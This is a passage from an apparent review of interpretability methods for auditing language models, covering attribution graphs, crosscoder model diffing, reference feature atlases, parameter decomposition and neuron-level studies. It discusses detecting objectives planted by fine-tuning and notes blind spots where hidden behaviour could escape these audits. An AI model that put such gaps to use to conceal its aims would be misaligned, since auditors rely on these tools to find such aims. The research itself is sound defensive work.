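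A cross-layer transcoder gives shorter explanations because its features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produce a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder needs Copenhagen features only in the first layer. But the model itself may have such a chain. The shorter explanation hides how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another in the longer one.

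To explain one output, the team builds a replacement model for that particular prompt:

1. They run the original model and record how strongly each token attends to the others, along with the factors by which the model rescales its residual stream.
2. They replace the MLP neurons with transcoder features.
3. At every layer and token, they add an error term, which is the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
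4. They hold the recorded attention and rescaling factors fixed.

The result reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. Without steps 3 and 4, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model picks the same next token as that model only about half the time.

With attention and rescaling fixed, the effects of earlier features on a later one simply add up. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

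A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes by which what s writes can reach what t reads. For a two-dimensional example without rescaling, suppose that s has a strength of 2 and writes the direction (0.5, 0), and that t reads with the weights (0.8, 0.3). If the only route is the residual stream, w is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.4, and the effect is 0.8. If another feature contributes −0.3 and an error term contributes 0.2, then t receives 0.7 in total and becomes active if its threshold is lower than that.

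In an attribution graph, these effects are edges between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the team removes the parts that matter least. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the explained behaviour by about 20%. People then group related features by hand, partly to undo feature splitting.

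For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows two sets of features working in parallel. One set computes the last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9, and the other estimates the size of the answer. Together they give 95. The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it on Claude itself by reversing the sign of chosen features. Reversing the ones for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which has the right tens digit and a wrong last digit, as the graph suggests. They advise against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

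Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for open models, and Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs, lists several independent versions of the method.

The graphs have gaps where an auditor would most want an explanation. They treat attention as fixed, so they do not show why the model attended to one token and not another. When Claude correctly chose option B, 1945, for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option but did not show how the model identified that option. The graphs also omit features that the model suppressed, even if their absence caused the behaviour. When Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace the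 refusal to its source. Hidden behaviour might appear on strange inputs like this one, and a transcoder trained on typical text is likely to do worst on them.

### Decomposing contributions

An attribution graph explains one output at a time. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, look for effects that recur across many inputs. Their method, CODEC, also uses a sparse autoencoder, but trains it on the neurons' contributions to the output instead of their activations, because a neuron can be strongly active and still have no effect on the answer, or make it less likely.

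The simplest measure of a contribution multiplies a neuron's activation h by the rate at which the output score y changes with it:

contribution = h · ∂y/∂h

Since that rate can fluctuate a lot, Melander and colleagues mostly use a version called integrated gradients, which averages it over several steps and makes the contributions add up to the score. They applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 50,000 photographs, using the score of whichever class the network ranked highest. The autoencoder then found "modes", groups of channels that tend to raise the score together. (A channel is a set of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image.)

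For each class, such as "black widow", the researchers identified the modes most closely associated with it. Removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in the top two modes for black widows sharply reduced the network's accuracy on those spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only those channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, they needed to remove fewer channels to stop the network recognising a class when they chose the channels using contributions rather than activations.

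The method can also show which parts of a picture a mode uses. For two modes associated with violins, these included shiny wood and hands. Hands appear in many pictures of violins, and a classifier that relies on such an accidental cue can develop a hidden bias. Melander and colleagues did not test how far the network depends on hands. Their method worked less well on vision transformers than on ResNet-50, and they have not yet used it to interpret a language model.

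### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers usually train a language model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it, with far less computation, to behave as an assistant. If an unwanted aim came from fine-tuning, looking for what changed during that stage may be easier than decomposing the whole model.

A crosscoder splits the activations of two models into features using one shared dictionary. Its encoder takes both models' activations on the same text and computes a single strength fᵢ for each feature. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the activation of the base model (the model before fine-tuning) and one for rebuilding that of the chat model. If the base direction's length is near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model this way in *Sparse Crosscoders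 for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Of a million features, between four and five thousand appeared to be exclusive to each model, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of these.

Many exclusive features were probably not exclusive at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the sparsity penalty, which for each feature is proportional to

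fᵢ(‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

One fault of the crosscoder is the shrinkage that also affects ordinary autoencoders. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's, and λ is 0.4. The penalty takes λ/2 = 0.2 off each, leaving 0.8 in the chat model and nothing in the base model, so the concept looks new to the chat model. The other fault is that the penalty on a shared feature is no smaller than the total penalty on a base-only and a chat-only feature that are active on the same inputs. Training therefore doesn't push the crosscoder to merge the two, and Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in identical directions.

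Researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most of the 3,176 features that the older crosscoder labelled chat-only failed a test of whether they were missing from the base model. With the BatchTopK rule in place of the penalty, most chat-only features passed. The researchers then added the half of these features that the new crosscoder ranked as most chat-specific to the base model's activations, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half. Many of the chat-only features were easy to interpret. For example, one responds when a user states something false, and separate refusal features respond to requests for dangerous instructions and to stereotypes.

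Newer crosscoders are designed to find differences between models that earlier ones miss. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different architectures. It reserves part of the dictionary for each model, which makes the crosscoder better at finding features that only one model has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) targets the subtle changes that come from fine-tuning on a narrow task. Other methods don't use a joint dictionary. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, fine-tunes an autoencoder trained on the original model and tracks which features change.

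Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that fine-tuning added from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. This is a serious limitation in a search for wrong objectives. If fine-tuning taught the scheduling assistant to suit the manager, it would not have needed to add any concepts, because the base model presumably already represented managers and free slots. Such a change might not appear among the chat-only features.

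### Reading a new model against a reference panel

Auditors do not always have the earlier version of a model, and an ordinary autoencoder has to be trained and labelled again for every new one. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead train one dictionary of 65,536 features on a panel of four models and label it once. To examine a fifth model, they run all five on the same text and fit only a decoder, D, that predicts the new model's activations h from the panel's feature strengths z. Whatever the prediction misses,

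r = h − Dz

goes to a second, smaller autoencoder, whose features describe what the panel does not account for.

Wu and Che tested this by fine-tuning models to pursue planted objectives: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's astronomy, and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the leftover features by how much more active they were on prompts that brought out the objective than on ordinary ones. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, across two model families. They also tried the older tools on one family, Mistral, where the best relevant feature ranked twelfth with an ordinary autoencoder and ninth with a crosscoder. Suppressing the top six leftover features during generation eliminated the planted behaviour in every case.

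The test was easier than a real audit because the ranking requires prompts that already bring out the objective. The test shows that the method can locate the source of a behaviour someone has noticed, but not that it would find an objective nobody suspected.

Wu and Che also found a cluster of features they had not planted, in Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The panel explained Qwen unusually badly, and the leftover features included this cluster, which concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. On prompts about social issues, Qwen framed every answer around law and order. Suppressing the cluster reduced this to 42% of answers and had essentially no effect on answers to 100 prompts about unrelated subjects.

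They describe this as a finding about Qwen relative to four models trained in the West, and a panel of more closely related models might not have singled out the cluster. Conversely, if all four models had learned the same bias from similar web text, the shared dictionary would probably contain it, and a new model with the same bias would look normal.

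## Splitting weights into mechanisms

A transcoder learns to imitate a layer, but it is usually much wider and may use a different nonlinear function, so it can perform computations that the original layer could not. Explaining a behaviour with transcoder features therefore does not show how the original weights produce it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to edit the weights precisely or predict what the model will do on other kinds of text.

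Some researchers therefore split the weights themselves. Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of pieces, and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Any combination of the pieces is a set of weights for the same architecture, so the decomposition cannot introduce a kind of computation that the architecture rules out.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the weights are the natural place to look for mechanisms, because training builds mechanisms by changing weights. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue using neurons scattered over several layers. According to the paper, a single direction in the space of all the network's weights still implements this fact. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output when the network uses the fact, while removing the direction doesn't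 affect the output on other inputs. This is an assumption, and Shi and colleagues report that some researchers question whether mechanisms simply add up in the weights.

### Splitting a small matrix

The weights between two sets of activations form a matrix, a table with one row for each output and one column for each input. The most recent methods split each matrix into rank-one pieces, which have the form

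P = u vᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of the piece is uᵢvⱼ. Given an activation x, the piece computes the number v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output. Researchers say the piece "reads" the direction v and "writes" the direction u.

For example, suppose a layer in the letting agency's network has two inputs. The first is 1 if the application mentions unpaid rent, and the second is 1 if the applicant comes from the district with the closed employer. With a semicolon between rows, the layer's matrix and one way of splitting it are

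[2, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 0; 1, 0] + [0, 1; 0, 3]

We'll call the two pieces A and B. An applicant from elsewhere who mentions unpaid rent has the input (1, 0). The whole matrix turns this into (2, 1), which comes entirely from A, so removing B changes nothing and removing A changes the output to (0, 0). An applicant from the district who doesn't mention unpaid rent has the input (0, 1). The output is (1, 3), which comes entirely from B, so B is needed for this applicant but not for the first.

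One could also split the matrix by rows:

[2, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 1; 0, 0] + [0, 0; 1, 3]

These pieces are also rank-one and have the same sum, so the sum alone does not determine the pieces. But with this split, processing any applicant requires both pieces. A method that searches for splits where each input requires only a few pieces will therefore choose the first one. An auditor would want that split too, because it puts the district's effect in its own piece.

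In a real layer, the directions that pieces read rarely line up with single inputs. There can also be more pieces than rows or columns, which matters under superposition. The toy network that packs five features into two dimensions has five mechanisms, but a standard technique such as singular value decomposition would return at most two pieces, one for each dimension. When a feature is absent, its piece may still write some interference, but one can remove the piece because the ReLU at the end of the network erases the interference. Whether a piece is needed therefore depends on the network's final output, not on the output of the piece's own layer.

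### From attribution to random removal

Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Its pieces are not rank-one matrices. Each is a full set of weights, as large as the network. Training adjusts them in three ways:

- It pushes the sum of the pieces towards the network's weights.
- For each input, it estimates from gradients how much each piece influences the output, keeps only the most influential pieces, and trains these to reproduce the original output. (A gradient shows how fast the output changes as one changes the weights slightly.)
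- It penalises pieces that spread over more layers or have a higher rank than they need.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so individual neurons took part in several functions. APD still found a piece for each function, but some pieces also contained part of a second function. In the toy model of superposition, the pieces pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were 6% to 11% too small. Training was also brittle, and the version with five features in two dimensions worked only after a special adjustment.

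*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) aims to fix three faults in APD. APD uses too much memory, because each piece takes up as much as the whole network. It works only if researchers choose roughly the right number of pieces to keep for each input, and nobody knows that number for a real network. It also relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a piece entirely.

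SPD uses rank-one pieces that each belong to a single matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, such a piece takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million. SPD also replaces the gradients and the fixed number of pieces with a learned quantity called causal importance. For each piece and each input, a small network predicts this importance as a value g between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that any fraction of the piece can be removed without changing the output, and 1 means that none of it can.

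To test these predictions, SPD multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and compares the network's new output with the original. If g is too low for a piece that matters, the outputs differ more and training raises g. A penalty on causal importance pushes every g down, so only pieces that the network uses should keep a high value. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models from the APD work and in two harder ones on which APD had failed, and its pieces did not shrink. Unlike APD, however, SPD splits a mechanism that spans several layers into several pieces, which researchers have to group afterwards.

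*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) then applied SPD to a real language model, OpenAI's early GPT-2 small, but used only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. The model needed 96 pieces for the two sentences. Suppressing one or two pieces in the first MLP made the correct sport much less likely for one athlete and had little effect on the other. With the golf piece suppressed, the model still named Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf. The piece seems to link the athlete to the sport but not the sport to the athlete, so an auditor who removed it would not remove all the model's information about the connection.

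### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a whole language model, though a small one, with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They want the pieces to meet four aims:

- The pieces add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- One can remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
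- Each piece is as simple as possible.

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C + Δ

where the P's are rank-one pieces and Δ is whatever they leave out. The sum is therefore exact by definition, and training tries to make Δ small. To test the pieces on an input, VPD replaces W with

W′ = m₁P₁ + m₂P₂ + … + m_C P_C + m_Δ Δ

Each multiplier m can take any value from the piece's causal importance g up to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole, while one with g = 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. The remainder Δ always counts as unneeded. In VPD, a single transformer predicts the causal importance of every piece from the original model's activations at all layers.

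Training minimises a sum of five terms, whose weights β the researchers choose:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

The first two terms measure how far the model's predictions move when W′ replaces W. L_stochastic draws the multipliers at random, as SPD does. L_adversarial uses gradients to search for the multipliers that move the predictions furthest. Random draws can easily miss a bad combination. If the output changed only when 20 particular pieces were absent and 20 others present, removing each piece with probability one half would produce that combination about once in a trillion tries.

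L_importance adds up the causal importances, each raised to a power p, and so favours using few pieces. L_Δ penalises the size of the remainder.

L_frequency is included because a rank-one piece can still combine two mechanisms. Suppose unpaid rent and the district both raise the same output, with the rank-one matrix [2, 1; 0, 0]. A single piece could respond to both cues. If the cues never occur together, each input needs only one piece whether or not the mechanisms are split, so counting the pieces needed for each input gives no reason to split them. L_frequency multiplies a piece's use by log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of times the network needs it in a batch of text. A combined piece needed 8 times has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Two separate pieces needed 4 times each have a total penalty of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19, so training favours the split. Bushnaq and colleagues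 saw signs that some decompositions still contained pieces that took part in two unrelated computations. They are not confident that their penalty is the best remedy, since nobody has a general measure of how simple a piece is.

### Why pieces that cancel both count as needed

The third aim, that one can remove unneeded pieces in any combination, is stricter than it may seem. Suppose a matrix contains the pieces

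C = [3, 0; 0, 0] and D = [−3, 3; 0, 0]

On the input (1, 0), C contributes (3, 0) and D contributes (−3, 0), so they cancel. Removing both leaves the output at (0, 0), but removing only C changes it to (−3, 0) and removing only D to (3, 0). A test that always removed the two together would class both as unneeded, but VPD also tests other combinations, so both have to count as needed.

Under the lenient test, combining correct explanations of different inputs can produce an incorrect one. On the second input, (0, 1), C contributes nothing and D contributes (3, 0), so only D is needed. The lenient explanation includes neither piece for the first input and only D for the second. Combining them gives an account that includes only D, which predicts (−3, 0) for the first input, but the network's output is (0, 0). The strict test includes both C and D for the first input, so the combined account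 is correct for both inputs.

In this case the strict test also leads to a better split. The sum of C and D is [0, 3; 0, 0], which is rank-one. This single piece is needed on the second input but not on the first, so merging C and D lowers the penalty on causal importance.

Pieces in different layers can also cancel each other, but they can't merge into one rank-one piece. Suppose one piece in the letting agency's network lowers the scores of applicants from the district and a later piece raises them back. Treating both as unneeded would hide a penalty that returns whenever the later piece isn't active.

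Without the strict test, a decomposition could amount to a lookup table of the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate piece for each training input, plus one more piece so that they all add up to the network's weights. When all the other pieces are removed together, each input's piece exactly reproduces the network's output on that input, even though the pieces have nothing to do with how the network works. Leaving a few of the supposedly unneeded pieces in place would expose this.

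A similar problem arose in their own model. To explain why it closes the bracket in "< u , v", they found just 14 pieces that gave the right prediction with all the others removed. The prediction failed completely when an adversarial search put some of the others back. A set that passed this search was far larger. VPD does not fully achieve its third aim on this model either, as Shi and colleagues also note.

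### The decomposed model

The model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They left the token tables whole and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. By the end of training, only 9,972 of these pieces were in use. The number per layer ranged from 848 in the second layer to 3,709 in the first. On average, the model needs 205 pieces at each position in a text, or about 2% of those in use.

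To test whether the pieces make sense to a reader, the researchers gave a language model several texts on which a piece was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick out the odd one. VPD's pieces did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. They also had a language model label the pieces, but the labels were sometimes wrong. For example, two pieces mostly respond to the position just after the start of a text, and their labels did not mention this.

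VPD's clearest advantage is that it also decomposes attention, which attribution graphs usually hold fixed. One matrix turns the activation at the current position into a "query", and another turns the activation at each available position into a "key". How much attention the current position t pays to a position s depends on how well the query matches the key. If both matrices are sums of rank-one pieces, the score for one head, leaving out an adjustment for distance, is

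score = Σ (v_c · x_t)(u_c · u_d)(v_d · x_s)

The sum runs over every pair of a query piece c and a key piece d, so researchers can study each pair's contribution to the score separately. In the second layer, one query piece is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key piece is active on the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is".

Most of these pieces span all six attention heads in their layer. Another pair, active on nearly every token, directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Anyone who studied the heads one by one would see only a fragment of this mechanism in each.

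### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders trained on the same model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. At any given number of active pieces or features, predictions worsened less with VPD. Because a transcoder feature and a rank-one piece are not the same size, they counted in three different ways, and the result held for each.

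The comparison gave VPD an advantage because VPD trains on the model's final predictions, whereas each transcoder had been trained only to match its own layer's output. Retraining the transcoders on the final predictions too eliminated VPD's clear lead. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer added about 0.23 to the prediction loss, while VPD added 0.42. On a geometric average, the correct next token became about 21% less likely with the transcoders and 34% less likely with VPD.

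The retrained transcoders did poorly on kinds of activations they weren't trained on. When transcoders replace several layers, a later one can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain errors from earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the original activations added 2.9 to 3.5 to the loss when they received activations with errors, and those trained on activations with errors added 1.6 to 2.2 when they received the original ones. VPD added 0.32 to 0.42 however the researchers tested it.

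They conclude that the transcoders had partly learned to make up for one another's errors instead of copying what each layer does, and that VPD has a higher loss because it avoids this. The size of the collapse supports this conclusion. Transcoders trained separately for each layer did not collapse, but together they still added between 0.56 and 0.99 to the loss. So VPD is not the most accurate method under every condition, but it stays accurate when the test conditions change. This stability is arguably more useful to an auditor who wants to know how a model will behave on new inputs.

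VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers gave it eight times as many pieces to work with, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the 9,972 figure), whereas transcoders used nearly all their features. However, VPD's results depend more on the random starting point than those of ordinary single-layer transcoders. When the researchers matched each piece with the most similar one from a second run, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5, both for the directions the pieces read and for those they write, compared with about 0.8 for the transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, an auditor who finds a separate piece for the district in one run may not find it in the next.

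### Editing the model by hand

If a piece really does what its label claims, changing the piece should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this on emoticons such as ":)" and ":(". They found six pieces in the third layer that are active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, and not on a colon elsewhere. They chose one and replaced the direction it writes with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". The edited matrix is

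W′ = W − (u + αo)vᵀ

Here u is the old direction, o is a direction of length 1 that favours the letter, and α sets the strength of the edit. The sign is negative because v · x is negative when this piece is active, so the two minus signs cancel. The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon and changed little else.

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a LoRA, a small addition to the same matrix, to make the same change. With 947 training examples, the LoRA disturbed the rest of the model less than the hand edit did. When trained on only 10, it did better than the hand edit on the text around the emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons for the few pieces of the model that handle nothing else. The edit is good evidence that this piece does what they thought, but it does not show that most pieces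 are as specialized.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) edited a somewhat larger model without decomposing all of it. Their method separates out only the mechanisms that chosen inputs use and leaves everything else in one large remainder. They also train the decomposition on ordinary text, because otherwise the pieces could have arbitrary effects on other inputs. On the four-layer model, extracting the mechanisms for CSS, a language for styling web pages, took about 7% of the computation that VPD had needed for the whole model.

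Vigouroux and Sharkey then turned to a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the token tables. It had learned from Python code to complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", with almost no change on other text. Swapping is a stricter test than removing pieces, because training never optimises the pieces for it. Short memorised phrases are an easy case, though, as they acknowledge. The method is also better suited to checking a particular suspicion than to searching for hidden biases in general, because someone must choose the inputs.

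### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) presents L3D, a method that decomposes gradients instead of looking for pieces that add up to the weights. For each input, L3D picks a second input at random and measures how far apart the network's two outputs are. It then computes the gradient of that distance, which shows how a small change in each weight would bring the outputs closer together or push them further apart. Finally, it learns a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them approximately reproduce the gradient for any pair.

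L3D recovered the expected mechanisms in toy networks. Chrisman and colleagues also tried it, with little computation or tuning, on one attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters. The 100 directions they learned together missed about 40% of the gradient, but many seemed to have a clear role. For instance, one mattered most after the word "Thank", where the model has to predict "you". On one block of an image classifier, the error was lower, about 23%, but many of the directions were harder to interpret.

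Gradients make L3D simpler than VPD, which has to predict the effect of removing every piece. But a gradient describes only very small changes to the weights, and removing a mechanism is a large change. In a toy network that squares its inputs, moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the intended output, though other outputs began to shift when the weights moved far enough. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients work as well as they do because current networks have more parameters than they need, which might not be true of future ones.

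### How far this is from current models

The largest language models have more than a trillion parameters, roughly 15,000 times as many as the model that VPD decomposed. In a post announcing their results, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) carried in May, Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the approach was "now more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

In a later test, the pieces VPD found in two larger models were hardly more coherent than random collections of text. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ran VPD on one matrix from each of three models and had a language model pick the odd text out of five, so that guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, but only 0.20 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.22 on Qwen 3 8B. Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and more careful tuning might have helped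 VPD. But they also tried settings that should have favoured it, and its scores stayed near chance.

Their own method, ASPD, scored 0.62 and 0.57 on the two larger models. It ties each piece to a feature of the activations, similar to those in a sparse autoencoder, and uses the piece only when that feature is active. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal does not have to pass back through all the later layers. On Qwen, removing the pieces most closely linked to a feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces. With VPD, removing the linked pieces was no more selective than removing random ones.

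ASPD gets these results partly by dropping two of VPD's aims. It does not train the pieces to add up to the weights or to be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that adding these requirements had mixed or harmful effects. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. ASPD handles larger models best, but it is closer than VPD to the feature methods that parameter decomposition was meant to improve on, and it may share some of their faults, such as feature splitting.

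Even ASPD has decomposed only one matrix of Qwen. The largest model Cao and colleagues fully decomposed is GPT-2 small, which has 72 matrices. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that fully decomposing frontier models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, and at that size researchers would have no known mechanisms to check the result against.

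## The views that a full decomposition is not needed

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition are both based on the belief that a network's own neurons are too tangled to study. If the neurons are readable, researchers don't need to train a second network or split the weights into thousands of pieces to find the network's parts. And if safety work requires few or no facts about a model's internals, being able to decompose the whole model matters less.

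### Whether researchers misread superposition

Nick Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* (2020), which described the neuron for cat faces and car fronts and gave an early example of superposition. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that the field, Cammarata included, misread this evidence.

If superposition explains why a neuron has several meanings, their combination is close to arbitrary, so knowing that a neuron responds to cats barely helps you predict what else it responds to. Cammarata thinks that a neuron's meanings are nearly always related, because during training a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to neighbouring ones. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't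 contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the first and last meanings were unrelated.

The two accounts make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, shrinking a network should make its neurons combine more unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons of smaller versions covered broader concepts instead. For example, a small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars.

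The classifier was an improved version of InceptionV1, the network that *Zoom In* had studied. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the original's last layer. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and a design that overloaded the later layers. The improved version used changes that designers had since made to such networks to help deep layers learn better. It had the same size and training data as the original, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

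*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it, and knows of no published circuit that spreads a feature across neurons this way and then recovers it.

The experiment with network size is the best part of this evidence, because it could have had the opposite result. The weak point is the judgement of what counts as easy to interpret, since people can find a common theme in many collections of pictures. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now thinks that the famous neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. But the images that Olah and colleagues generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets,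 which a V shape does not obviously explain. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

### What neurons in language models do

Many current language models use a kind of neuron that multiplies two weighted sums:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the neuron's input, and g and u are lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, close to zero for very negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones. It works as a gate, so the neuron does almost nothing when g · x is very negative. When the gate is open, a can be positive or negative, depending on u · x. The neuron adds a times a fixed direction w to the residual stream, which pushes the stream towards w when a is positive and away from w when a is negative. The two signs can have different meanings, so Cammarata calls them poles and counts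 them separately.

In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier estimates were far lower. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

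Some of the difference comes from better tools. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and seemed to have unrelated jobs as well. In those other cases, it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which an automated tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Some of the difference comes from definitions. Cammarata says the share of neurons with one job depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

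In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, gave more systematic evidence from another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). In this mixture-of-experts model, many neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few experts for each token. The team first removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every pass through the model, which raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. They then studied which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and how later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

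Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The team removed a neuron and put predicted activations in its place. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that a perfect description could have undone.
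- From the descriptions, a model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A wrong description can easily pass the first test. Ameisen and colleagues first gave one of their features the mistaken label "sums that end in 5", which would probably have passed because random text contains few such sums. The last test is harder because the descriptions have to work on text that nobody had collected. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

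Support has also come from outside Goodfire, in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

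They also tried to make the model get facts wrong. This usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. This comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted, and it needs no dictionary of features or labelled examples.

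### What the neuron studies leave open

The choice of text may make neurons look more readable than they are. Shone and Dunlap note that in earlier work, explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. The forum writer testingthewaters, who objects to the prompts behind Goodfire's claim, proposes testing the model by giving it recent observations from a randomly generated system and asking for the next one. No neuron could have learned that system in training, so the model has to work it out from the prompt. Other suggestions include glitch tokens, which are rare strings that make a model behave strangely, and the documents in which a developer tells a model how to act.

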